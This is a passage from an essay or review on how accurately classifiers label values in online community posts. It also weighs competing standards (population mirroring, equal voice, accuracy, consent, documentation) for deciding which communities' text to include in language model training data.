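In *Making Online Communities ‘Better’*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff surveyed 212 members of 627 subreddits, asking them to describe in their own words what they valued in those communities. The researchers sorted the 1,481 responses into nine broad categories, including content quality, trust, diversity, group size and moderators. Agreement on the sorting was high, with a kappa of 0.874. Classifying people's statements of what they value is presumably much easier than inferring their values from their posts.

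Self-reports avoid the problems posed by sarcasm and by posts that describe a value without supporting it. But Borenstein and colleagues criticise the method for its small scale and selection bias. The 212 respondents cannot represent 627 communities, and people who answer surveys may be unusually committed members. *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, a larger survey by Weld and colleagues, reached 2,769 users in 2,151 subreddits, still little more than one person per subreddit.

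In these surveys, "values" also refers to what members want from their community. A member of r/HOA might want accurate legal advice and fair moderators but have no wish to say whether conformity is good. Knowing this would help someone who runs the forum, but a developer couldn't use it to work out which opinions a model might learn from the forum.

When Goyal and colleagues compared their upvote-based values with the survey categories, they found matches for 11 of the 29 subcategories. Many of the others concerned things that no one could judge from a single comment, such as whether the group is a good size or whether its members follow the rules.

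## How accurate value labels are, and what their errors do to a selection

Value classifiers, including those in the Reddit study, make many mistakes. The effect on a choice of training text depends on whether error rates differ between communities. A classifier can still rank communities correctly if its error rates are the same in all of them, but if it misses a value more often in one community's posts than in another's, it can show a difference between two communities that express the value equally often.

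### Precision, recall and kappa

Suppose 20 of 100 posts endorse tradition. A classifier flags 25 posts as endorsing it and is right about 15 of them. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 15/25, or 60 percent. Its recall, the share of the endorsing posts that it finds, is 15/20, or 75 percent. It wrongly flags 10 of the 80 other posts, so its false-positive rate is 12.5 percent. Precision matters most when a developer wants to add posts that endorse tradition, and recall matters most when the developer wants to find all of them.

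These figures depend on knowing the right labels, which researchers usually get from people. They often measure how much those people agree by calculating kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

### Ten values in 1,000 Russian texts

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), two people independently chose the main Schwartz value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts and agreed on 62.4 percent of them. People choosing at random among ten values would agree about 10 percent of the time, so kappa is (0.624 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.58.

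People would probably agree less often about ordinary posts, because the researchers started with 43,165 texts labelled by two language models and considered only the third of them on which both models chose the same value. However, the annotators had to name a single main value, so two people who both saw tradition and conformity in a text would count as disagreeing if they ranked them differently.

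A test of 20 models used the label that the two models had agreed on as the correct answer. The 20 models chose it 68.3 percent of the time on average, and the best, Gemma-4-26B, chose it 85.9 percent. An answer key written by models could inflate other models' scores, but the average was slightly higher, at 70.6 percent, on the 611 texts where both people had also chosen the key's label.

The table shows how often the models mislabeled one value as another, as a percentage of the texts whose correct label was the first value.

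| Correct value | Value the models chose instead | How often, % | The reverse error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5 | 2.9 |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7 | 2.3 |

Three of these four errors occur mostly in one direction. The models often mislabelled texts about fairness to everyone as texts about kindness to particular people, and seldom did the opposite. They found only 47.5 percent of the universalism texts, although 83.3 percent of their universalism labels were correct. These labels could make a forum that argues for equal rights look like one whose members mainly look after their friends.

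As a result, the models' labels overall overstated the share of self-direction, stimulation and hedonism by 4.9 percentage points and understated the share of security, conformity and tradition by 3.0 points. A developer who used these labels to check a corpus would underestimate how much tradition it contains and might add more than intended.

The errors also depend on the model. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71 percent of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66 percent of the stimulation texts as hedonism, so two developers using these models could draw opposite conclusions about the same forum. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a similar risk in social science. Some models label text too leniently and others too neutrally, so a researcher who switches models halfway through a project could reverse a finding without noticing.

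The Russian test was easier than labeling ordinary writing because every text expressed some value and each value was equally common. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested classifiers on 14,569 English sentences, about half of which express none of Schwartz's 19 refined values. The most common value appears in 8.6 percent of the sentences in their data, and the rarest, humility, in 0.24 percent. Yeste and Rosso trained a version of DeBERTa, the kind of model the Reddit study used for relevance, on about 45,000 similar sentences. Its F1 score, averaged over the 19 values, was only 0.29. A much larger language model that was given definitions of the values but had no such training scored 0.24.

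Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, labelled values in two steps, much as the Reddit study's pair of classifiers did, and got better results. One language model identifies which of the ten values a text concerns, and another classifies whether the text encourages, discourages or merely discusses each one. On 240 examples, the models' labels agreed with people's with a kappa of about 0.62. Two people agreed more closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.75 for which values were present and 0.81 when the labels included stance.

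### How far readers differ

Two people working on the same project may come to share an understanding of the labels that other readers lack. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from real X feeds. After some training and a short test, each person rated 30 posts on the 19 refined values, from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for equality in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed substantially about humility.

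The rank correlation between two readers' ratings of the same post averaged only 0.20. This measure understates agreement when most ratings are zero. If two readers each see a trace of one value, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. The form may also have added disagreement, because it showed readers the specific values in a broad group only if they had marked the group as present.

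But the differences between readers were partly systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and stimulation, how strongly a reader held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see hedonism, stimulation and humility. A developer who hired different readers would therefore get different labels for the same posts.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, compared GPT-4o with these readers on 4,503 of the posts (their main text gives 4,562). GPT-4o's ratings differed from the readers' average by 0.95 points, while a typical reader's ratings differed from the average of the other readers by 1.07. The model did worse than a typical reader on stimulation, achievement and personal security.

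Coming close to readers' average rating is easier than being right about a post. Suppose four readers rate a post 0, 0, 6 and 6. Each of them is 4 points from the average of the other three, while a model that answers 3 matches the average of all four, although no reader gave the post a 3. For a rare value, a program that always answered 0 would also come close to the average. When Epstein and colleagues compared GPT-4o with individual readers instead, using a simpler prompt, the correlation was 0.165, lower than the 0.20 between two readers. The same model can therefore look better or worse than a person on much the same posts, depending on the measure.

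### Whose reading counts as correct

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that researchers often shouldn't treat a model's disagreement with people as the model's mistake, although this is the usual practice. They and 13 language models independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, on questions such as whether a text is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric. None of the questions was about Schwartz values.

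In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, the models matched a coder 89 percent of the time on texts where the other two coders agreed, but only 66 percent of the time where those two disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that the coders disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions rather than from weak models.

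This convincingly explains which texts are hard. It doesn't show that the models are right about the easier ones, because models and people can share a bias. Three doctoral students in political science might also agree on readings that a forum's members would find absurd.

Clearer instructions resolved some of the disagreement. Rewriting the rules for one task to add definitions and guidance for mixed cases raised agreement between coders from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa. The Reddit study's instructions could also benefit from clarification, since they counted a post lamenting a broken tradition as opposing tradition. A rule for such cases would increase agreement, but only because someone had decided which reading coders should use.

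Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous. Suppose 150 of a community's 1,000 posts clearly endorse a value and another 100 could be read either way. The community then endorses the value in 15 to 25 percent of its posts. If another community's range is 20 to 30 percent, the labels aren't enough to tell which community endorses the value more.

A developer could also let a post's author or members of its community make the final decision on its value labels. Authors know what they meant, but a developer can't ask them about millions of old posts. Members are more likely to understand the jokes, but they may also see their own values in one another's posts, as Epstein's readers seem to have done.

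### How unequal errors create a false difference

Suppose two communities each endorse a value in 20 percent of their posts, and everyone agrees which posts those are. A classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of the other posts in both. It finds 80 percent of the endorsing posts in the first community but only 50 percent in the second, perhaps because the second community's members use words that were rare in its training data. The measured rates are:

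- first community: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 20 percent
- second community: 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14 percent

The first figure is right only because the missed posts and the false alarms happen to cancel. A developer who kept only communities with a measured share of at least 18 percent would drop the second one. A developer who wanted equal amounts of endorsing text from both would take 0.20/0.14 = 1.43 times as much text from the second, which is 43 percent too much.

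The classifier's overall accuracy would not reveal this. It labels 92 percent of the first community's posts correctly and 86 percent of the second's, which looks respectable. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies a result that epidemiologists have known since the 1950s. The error in a comparison between two groups depends on the difference between their net errors, not on overall accuracy.

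When a value is rare, most of the posts a classifier flags for it can be mislabeled, even if the classifier works equally well everywhere. Suppose only 1 percent of posts endorse a value, and the classifier again has 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate. Of 10,000 posts, 100 endorse the value, and the classifier flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only 80 of the 575 flagged posts, or 14 percent, endorse the value. A developer who added the flagged posts to a corpus would mostly be adding posts that don't endorse the value. Deleting the flagged posts would remove about six such posts for every one the developer meant to remove.

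### Correcting the measured rates

If a developer knows a classifier's error rates, a standard formula gives the true share of posts:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate)/(recall − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers now use it for labels from language models, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. It gives (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 20 percent for the first community and (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05) = 20 percent for the second, which removes the false difference between them.

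To measure the error rates, someone has to label a separate sample of posts from each community by hand. If the developer measured recall only in the first community and used that figure for both, the second community's corrected share would be (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 12 percent, and the correction would widen the false gap from 6 points to 8.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a similar failure with real data. Language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but after correction with error rates shared by both models, it appeared 22 or 33 points less accurate, depending on the grader. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave intervals too wide to be useful. The graders were barely better than chance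 on the first model's answers, so the formula divided by a number close to zero, which magnified small errors.

Another method did better. It starts from the average of the hand labels and uses the automatic labels only to refine it. It got the direction of the difference right but estimated its size at 13 to 15 points. The groups compared were AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to communities.

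The hand-labelled posts must also resemble the posts the developer wants to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing both samples the same way, because error rates from a convenient test set can be wrong for the full collection. The Reddit study's test posts couldn't be used to estimate error rates for its full collection, because the researchers had picked them for their high, middling or low relevance scores.

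Sample size is a more serious obstacle. In a community that endorses a value in 20 percent of its posts, a random sample of 200 contains about 40 endorsing posts. If the true recall is 80 percent, the estimate could easily fall between 68 and 92 percent. If only 1 percent of posts endorse the value, the sample contains about two, far too few to estimate recall. The false-positive rate matters even more in this case. If the true rate is 5 percent, the classifier flags 5.75 percent of all posts. If the developer estimates that rate at 4 percent, the corrected share is 2.3 percent, and if the estimate is 6 percent, the corrected share is negative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for rare events in police crash reports, warns that a corrected count becomes meaningless when true cases are about one in a thousand.

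Labelling 200 posts from each of the Reddit study's 11,616 subreddits would take about 2.3 million labels. Epstein and colleagues paid readers $15 for about an hour's work, which included rating 30 posts, or roughly 50 cents a post. At that price, having one reader label each post would cost about $1.2 million. A large AI company could afford this, but labels from a single reader would be unreliable, and the sample would still be too small for rare values.

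The correction also depends on whose labels are used as the standard. In *AraCrypto-ML*, Bessghaier, Rouine and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 10,000 Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by function, such as teaching or promoting. The model labelled 23.3 percent educational. The corrected figure was 12.7 percent using one annotator's labels, 24.0 percent using another's, and 19.5 percent using a final set in which a third person had settled the disagreements. The formula removed the model's errors relative to each standard, but the result still depended mostly on which standard the researchers used.

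Even a perfect correction fixes only the estimate for the community. It doesn't show which posts the classifier got wrong, so a developer who selects individual posts labeled with a rare value would still get mostly unrelated text.

### Irony, quotation, dialect and translation

Some kinds of writing, such as sarcasm, are likely to cause more errors on some forums than on others. A member of the residents' forum might write, "Thank goodness the board saved us from a blue door." A classifier that takes this literally will record support for conformity. If a third of the hostile posts on that forum are sarcastic and the classifier misreads them all, it will measure 60 percent hostility instead of 90. It would not make this error on a forum whose members write plainly.

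Language models and people both have trouble with irony. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with individual readers' labels on two collections of text, one possibly ironic and the other possibly sarcastic. The model disagreed with readers 23 to 39 percent of the time, depending on their demographic group and the prompt. With one type of prompt on the sarcasm collection, it disagreed with Black readers 38 percent of the time and with readers from other ethnic groups 23 to 30 percent of the time. On the irony collection, the disagreement rate did not differ between groups.

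Quotation causes a similar problem, because people often repeat a view to attack it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave their model the quoted post along with the new one. For replies, they averaged the scores of all the posts in the conversation. If a post scores 6 for tradition and a reply that mocks it scores 0, the average is 3, which describes neither. Averaging may be reasonable for ranking a feed, where the user sees the whole exchange, but in labelling a community it would credit critics with the views they criticise. Their scale also gives 0 both to posts that oppose a value and to posts unrelated to it.

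There is less evidence on dialect. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a model may do worse on particular linguistic styles or demographic groups because of its training data. The sarcasm result concerns who read the text, so it can't show whether a model mislabels what Black people write. Before comparing a forum written mostly in a dialect with one in standard English, a developer should test whether the model mislabels the dialect.

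Translation adds errors only to the communities that need it, so recall can differ between languages even if the classifier is equally accurate on all English text. The Russian study suggests that a developer could skip translation, since models labelled the original texts fairly well. The developer would still need hand-labelled posts in each language to check whether the models work equally well in all of them.

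### Disagreement within a community

A profile made of averages hides disagreement within a forum, even if every label is right. If half of a forum's posts have a stance of +0.8 towards tradition and half have −0.8, the average is 0, the same as in a forum where nobody feels strongly. A developer who wanted examples of people arguing about tradition could not use the averages to tell the two forums apart.

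Dropping a community for its average stance also removes its dissenters. In the earlier example, the residents' forum supplies 90 of the 170 friendly posts about homeowners' associations, so a developer who dropped the forum as hostile would delete more than half of those posts. They would also lose the only friendly posts by people who have to follow the rules without making them. Reporting the share of posts for and against each value, instead of one average, would show this without extra work.

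### Choosing a theory of values

Labels also depend on which values the researchers chose to look for. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects 16 datasets based on four theories. Besides Schwartz's, the theories include Moral Foundations Theory, which has five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), and Morality-as-Cooperation, whose seven dimensions include property and deference. The complaint about the blue door concerns conformity and self-direction on Schwartz's list, but it could concern authority, fairness or property on the others. A developer who balanced a corpus by Schwartz's values could leave it lopsided on property rights, which they had not measured.

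Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose Schwartz's theory because it describes which values conflict. They contrast it with *Alexandria* (2025), a library that draws on six value systems but doesn't represent tensions between values. However, a single post can involve values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. The complaint about the door does, because the writer defends one value against an opposing one.

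Yeste and Rosso tested whether using the circle of values makes a classifier more accurate. Penalising the classifier during training for choosing values far from the correct ones on the circle helped no more than the same penalty with the values in random order. Adjusting the finished labels to favour neighbouring values and discourage opposite ones made them fit the circle better but barely changed their accuracy (F1 was 0.294, compared with 0.293 before).

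Researchers can extract values from the text itself, as Friedman and colleagues do, instead of using a fixed list. This can turn up values that nobody thought to look for. But a developer who wants to compare communities must still decide which extracted statements count as the same value, and that brings back some of the theorist's choices.

Even with a fixed theory, the wording of the prompt or the way the task is divided can change the labels. Chen and colleagues found that a model identified moral foundations in Reddit comments much better when it labeled all five at once than when it labeled them one at a time. Its F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Some of the human labels in their examples also look doubtful. Annotators labeled the sentence "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships" as not about liberty, but the model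 labeled it as about liberty.

### What better models can fix

Weak or outdated models explain some of these results. The best model in the Russian study made less than half as many errors as the average one, and better prompts help too. After Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 600 posts about which readers had largely agreed, its correlation with individual readers rose from 0.165 to 0.294, well above the 0.20 between two readers. Better models should confuse neighbouring values less often, miss fewer jokes and produce fewer false positives for rare values. Their error rates may also be more even across communities, but a developer would have to check this with labelled samples.

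No model can find a single correct label for a post that reasonable people read differently. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) traces such disagreement to ambiguous instructions, flawed theories and annotators' stable biases, and calls it largely unavoidable. That seems right about theories and biases but too pessimistic about instructions, given how much clearer ones helped Nakamura and colleagues. A better model also can't tell whether a writer was sincere if nothing in the text or its context shows it, and an average of its labels still wouldn't show how divided a community is.

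However, a model can learn to predict how a particular person would read a post. Epstein and colleagues built a version that used each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions, and its predictions correlated with that reader's ratings at 0.33. The improvement over the shared model was larger for men and for Republicans, which suggests that the shared labels had matched their judgments less well. A developer could use such a model to check whether a community's label depends on who is reading, but would still have to choose whose labels to use when selecting text.

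## Which communities should be included, and by what standard

Even perfect value labels would only describe what each community writes. To choose text with them, a developer also needs a standard for whose text to include and how much of it. Some standards are already in use. The makers of TildeOpen dropped Russian text on political topics, and China's rules exclude sources with too much forbidden content. Researchers have proposed several others, and their disagreements are mostly about fairness and power, which experiments can inform but not settle.

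### Mirroring a population

A developer could try to make a corpus resemble the population it came from, as pollsters do with a sample. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) argues for proportional representation in what models write, so that their answers reflect the range of views across communities instead of being homogeneous. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggests that training a model on more text from a population should make it represent that population better. This standard is appealing because the developer doesn't have to decide whose opinions are good.

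Suppose a country has three communities whose shares of the population differ from their shares of the available text:

| Community | Population, % | Text, % | Weight to mirror the population | Weight for equal voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| B | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 6.7 |

Each community's weight is its target share divided by its current share. To match the population, the developer would show the model all of A's text three times, all of C's twice, and 40 percent of B's once.

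Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that mirrors a population will often repeat common opinions, even harmful ones, and that a general chatbot has no obvious population to mirror. A developer could name a population, as pollsters do, and rule out unreasonable answers first. This is workable, but the developer would still have to judge which opinions are reasonable.

A good match with the whole population can also hide serious errors about the groups in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that matches the overall figures but reverses the views of both subgroups. Suppose half of a city's residents are young and half are old, and 80 percent of the young but only 20 percent of the old want more car-free streets. A model that swaps the two groups' views still gets the overall figure of 50 percent right. Anyone who tries to match a population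 should therefore check each group separately.

### Giving small groups a larger share

Mirroring leaves community C with 10 percent of the corpus, which may be too little for a model to learn how its members argue. Equal voice would give each community a third. Extra weight is easiest to defend when a group writes little for reasons other than its size, such as poverty or censorship. Sorensen and colleagues note that under-represented users sometimes face extra harassment online. They suggest aligning a community's moderation program with a jury that features these users.

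They also describe a formula that makes the trade-off between majorities and minorities explicit. If *n* people give an answer the ratings *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, its overall score is ((1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)). When α is 0, this is the ordinary average, and as α grows, it approaches the lowest rating. Suppose three communities rate one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first answer scores higher when α is 0 (6.3 against 5.7), but the second scores higher when α is large, because its lowest rating is 5 rather than 1. The formula can't determine the right α, but a developer who uses it has to choose one explicitly.

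The main difficulty with equal voice is that the result depends on how someone counts the groups. If community C, which has 10 percent of the population, splits into two forums, there are four communities with a quarter of the corpus each, and C's members supply half of the text. Fringe groups can also ask for more representation, and *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which proposes a way to add missing communities to a model, warns that hateful ones might do so. A developer could address both problems by giving extra weight only for a specific reason, such as a language having few websites, and by limiting how much any group can gain.

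Extra weight also creates a technical problem, because a small community has only so much text. If the corpus in the example has a billion tokens, community C wrote 50 million of them. For C to supply a third of a billion training tokens, the model would have to go through its text about 6.7 times. Mohri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that returns diminish after about four passes. If the developer stops at four, C supplies 200 million tokens, and the developer must cut the other two communities to the same amount to keep the shares equal, which shrinks the training text by 40 percent.

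Seven passes are possible, since Olmo 3's developers repeated their best documents that many times. But repetition adds no new writers or arguments. If sixteen people dominate a forum, the model trains on the same sixteen people's posts seven times. Repetition also makes the model more likely to memorise their posts word for word, which is a serious drawback if they were writing in a support group.

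Some languages have so little text that no reasonable amount of repetition is enough. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of openly licensed web pages with 87.5 billion tokens of English and 197 million of Frisian, a language of the northern Netherlands. A developer would have to repeat the Frisian text about 440 times to match the amount of English. For such a language, adding new text by its speakers would help much more than giving the existing text more weight.

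Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested repetition on a smaller problem. They simulated groups of annotators who labelled offensive language and hate speech but did not represent the population. Training on these labels hardly changed the classifiers' accuracy but made their probabilities less reliable. Copying the labels of under-represented annotators until each group matched its share of the population corrected the problem. This worked for labels because a copy only has to count as another vote, but a copied forum post may differ from what another member would have written.

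### Selecting for accuracy and low harm

A developer could judge a text only by whether it is accurate and harmless, regardless of who wrote it. False claims about vaccines don't become more useful for training when many people post them. Van Oort and colleagues apply a version of this standard to GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. They avoid Reddit and most of Common Crawl because these may contain many "discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions", and they prefer curated or moderated text. They can be this selective because they intend the model more for interpreting documents that users give it than for answering from what it learned in training.

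Accuracy is a good standard for the date of an election, but it can't determine how much a society should value tradition. Judgements of harm also depend on who makes them, and filters apply them badly. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites the filter for C4, which was supposed to remove harmful text but also removed African American English and LGBTQ text. The GPT-NL team's choices are also hard to reconcile with their own rule. They avoided Reddit partly because of outdated opinions, but included archive collections in which every work is at least 100 years old.

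A defender of the standard could apply it only to factual claims and check which groups' text it excludes. This would fix many of its problems, but the developer would then need a different standard for posts about religion, family or homeowners' associations.

### Including everything and deciding later

Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that a large enough model predicts text best without any filter. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should train a model even on text that nobody wants it to imitate, because they can then control its behaviour better.

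Researchers trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. The more of it a base model was trained on, the more toxic its output was, but the better it recognised toxicity. The researchers then shifted the internal activations away from toxicity while the models generated text. With this correction, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained only on C4.

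The researchers' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so a rare concept ends up sharing a direction with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the training text, pushing the model away from it also damages the concepts that share its direction. With more examples, toxicity gets a more distinct direction, and the developer can suppress it with less damage. The models were small, and toxicity is easier to recognise than most values, so the same may not hold for tradition or self-direction. The researchers tested up to 25 percent 4chan text to make sure that their range included the best amount, and they don't recommend using that much.

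If developers leave values to post-training, however, it matters how well post-training represents different people, and at present it represents them poorly. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany, using a distance that is 0 for a perfect match. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, post-training raised the distance from Japanese answers from 0.33 to 0.51. Part of this increase occurs because post-trained models put most of their probability on one answer. But Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, also found that instruction tuning made models worse at adopting a particular person's judgements and at giving varied answers to questions with many good ones.

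Safety researchers have a different objection. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that it is safer to filter dangerous knowledge out before pretraining, because safeguards added later are not yet robust. This is a good argument for filtering out instructions for making weapons, but a weaker one for filtering out opinions, since a model that can explain why some people support monarchy is not dangerous.

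Post-training can also improve. Sorensen developed Spectrum Tuning, a method that makes models better at following instructions and representing varied views. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives a reason why ordinary preference data miss some values. People can only choose between the answers a model offers, and those answers rarely expressed traditional values or values related to economic and physical security. Models learned these values better when the researchers made the answers more varied. The researchers then collected over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people, far more than most developers ask about values, but from only five countries: the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India.

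### Letting communities decide

A consent standard lets writers decide what happens to their writing, while all the standards above leave that decision to a developer. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster whose language models use a corpus that the Māori community governs as its own treasure, under a special licence. The case for consent is especially strong when a community has reason to distrust outsiders, or when its members wrote for one another rather than for the public.

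Van Oort and colleagues also require permission, but from copyright holders rather than communities. They use text only if its licence allows commercial use or its owner has agreed in writing. This rules out Wikipedia, whose licence requires anyone who adapts its text to share the result on the same terms. Their public corpus has 523 billion tokens, less than a tenth of Olmo 3's main corpus. About 36 billion of those tokens are new Dutch text.

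Requiring consent can also skew a corpus, as opt-outs from crawling seem to have done with news. A developer can reduce the skew by approaching and paying missing communities, as GPT-NL's developers did in a small way by working with Dutch archives and other organisations. It is also often unclear who can consent. Reddit can license a forum's posts without asking its members, and a vote of the members would bind the minority who objected. Even when consent is clear, it only determines which text a developer may use, not how much weight each community should get.

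### Leaving the mix alone and documenting it

Another option is to leave the proportions as they are and publish them, as Ceron and colleagues recommend. Murray-Rust and colleagues give a philosophical reason for this. Calling something biased means saying that it departs from a standard. The law may supply a standard for a program that screens job applicants, but nothing supplies one for a general language model. So they would rather developers state the perspective their model's output reflects, take responsibility for it and let others contest it. They reject both the idea that the output could reflect no perspective and Neuman's suggestion that it might reflect every perspective because the model contains so many people's.

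Documentation alone does not change a model, so it helps users only if they can choose a different one. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models from five countries took much the same position on abstract political questions, and called the apparent choice between them a "diversity illusion". A user who learned that a model's corpus leaned left might therefore find no real alternative. The best reply to this objection is that every other standard needs the same information. For example, nobody can make a corpus mirror a population, or check that a developer has done so, without knowing who wrote the text.

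### From what people post to what a model should value

Choosing communities by their value labels often means inferring what members value from what the community posts. That inference is unsafe, and the labels from Borenstein and colleagues did not support it when compared with country surveys. A developer who wants a model to reflect what Poles value should begin with a survey of Poles and use labels only to describe the text.

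The other step is from what people value to what a model ought to value. Suppose an accurate survey showed that 60 percent of a country wanted to ban a minority religion. That would not mean a chatbot should recommend the ban in 60 percent of its answers, or at all. Any conclusion about what the chatbot should say also requires a premise about what chatbots are for. One such premise is that a tool for the whole public should reflect the public's views wherever reasonable people disagree. Many people would accept that, but it is a moral claim, and the argument about which communities to include is largely about such claims.

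People may also want a model to have values different from their own. A devout Catholic might want an assistant that explains Islam fairly, and a fierce opponent of homeowners' associations might want one that can tell him whether his association's fine is legal. Asking people which answers they prefer shows what they want from a model more directly than labelling their posts does, although people do not always prefer the better answer.

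### Whether leaving a view out makes a model neutral

Excluding a community's text may make a model less likely to share that community's views, but experiments with toxic text suggest that the model may also fail to recognise them. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text made a model less likely to write it but also worse at identifying it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model trained without 4chan text was also worse at identifying toxic text. Such a model could be a poor moderator because it would miss insults that members of the forum would recognise at once.

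A model will probably learn something about a political view even without its supporters' text, because opponents write about it too. If a developer deletes the board members' forum, the model is still trained on what angry residents say about boards. It then learns the boards' position mainly from people who dislike it, and may describe that position unfairly while appearing well informed. This is a reason to prefer adding text to removing it. Adding text was also more successful than removing it in Tice and colleagues' experiment on AI behaviour.

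### What a pluralistic model would do

Much of the disagreement about which communities to include comes from different ideas of what a model should do with their views. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* illustrates with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

If asked whether a city should expand its car-free zones, an Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, such as expanding them, expanding them with exemptions, or keeping the streets open to cars. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when asked, such as that of a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population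 do.

These three kinds of model need different corpora. A distributional model needs the right proportions, at least if its developer relies on pretraining to produce them. For the other two, proportions matter less than having enough of each view for the model to learn it well, so a small community's text can be valuable even if it never affects the most common answer. One of them also requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable enough to present. The other will produce stereotypes if it steers too crudely, as when Anthropic's model greatly exaggerated Russians' disapproval of sex outside marriage.

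### Five uses for a value label

Removing a community is only one thing a developer can do with its label. The uses differ in how much damage a wrong label does, which is important because labels are so often wrong:

| Use | Effect of a wrong label | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing text | The model never sees the text | Retrain the model |
| Reweighting text | The model sees the text too often or too seldom | Retrain the model |
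| Tagging text | The model learns to connect the text with the wrong tag | Stop using the tag, or retrain |
| Training a small model for each community | One small model misrepresents its community | Replace that small model |
| Auditing only | The audit is wrong | Correct the audit |

Tagging means adding a note, such as the source or a score, to each text during training. Researchers have tagged text with toxicity scores, although Li and colleagues balanced low toxicity and general ability better by adjusting the model's activations instead. A tag lets the model learn from both board members and residents while distinguishing how they write. A forum's name may be a better tag than its values, because the developer knows the name but only estimates the values.

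*Modular Pluralism* keeps the communities separate. The researchers trained six small models, one on each of the partisan and non-political collections of news and Reddit posts that Feng and colleagues had used. A larger model then uses their comments in one of three ways. For an Overton answer, it summarises the comments from all six. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective. For a distributional answer, it estimates the probability of every possible answer from each comment separately, then takes a weighted average of these estimates.

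The weights given to the communities are easy to change. Suppose the models for communities A, B and C lead to probabilities of 20, 70 and 90 percent for "yes". Weighted by population, the average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 90 = 42 percent. Weighted by the amount of text, it is 61 percent, and with equal weights it is 60 percent. Making the same comparison by reweighting the corpus would require training a new model. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) predicts a population's answers more accurately than *Modular Pluralism* by modelling differences between and within demographic groups. It got its best results with equal weights but cautions that this "is not a universal fairness rule".

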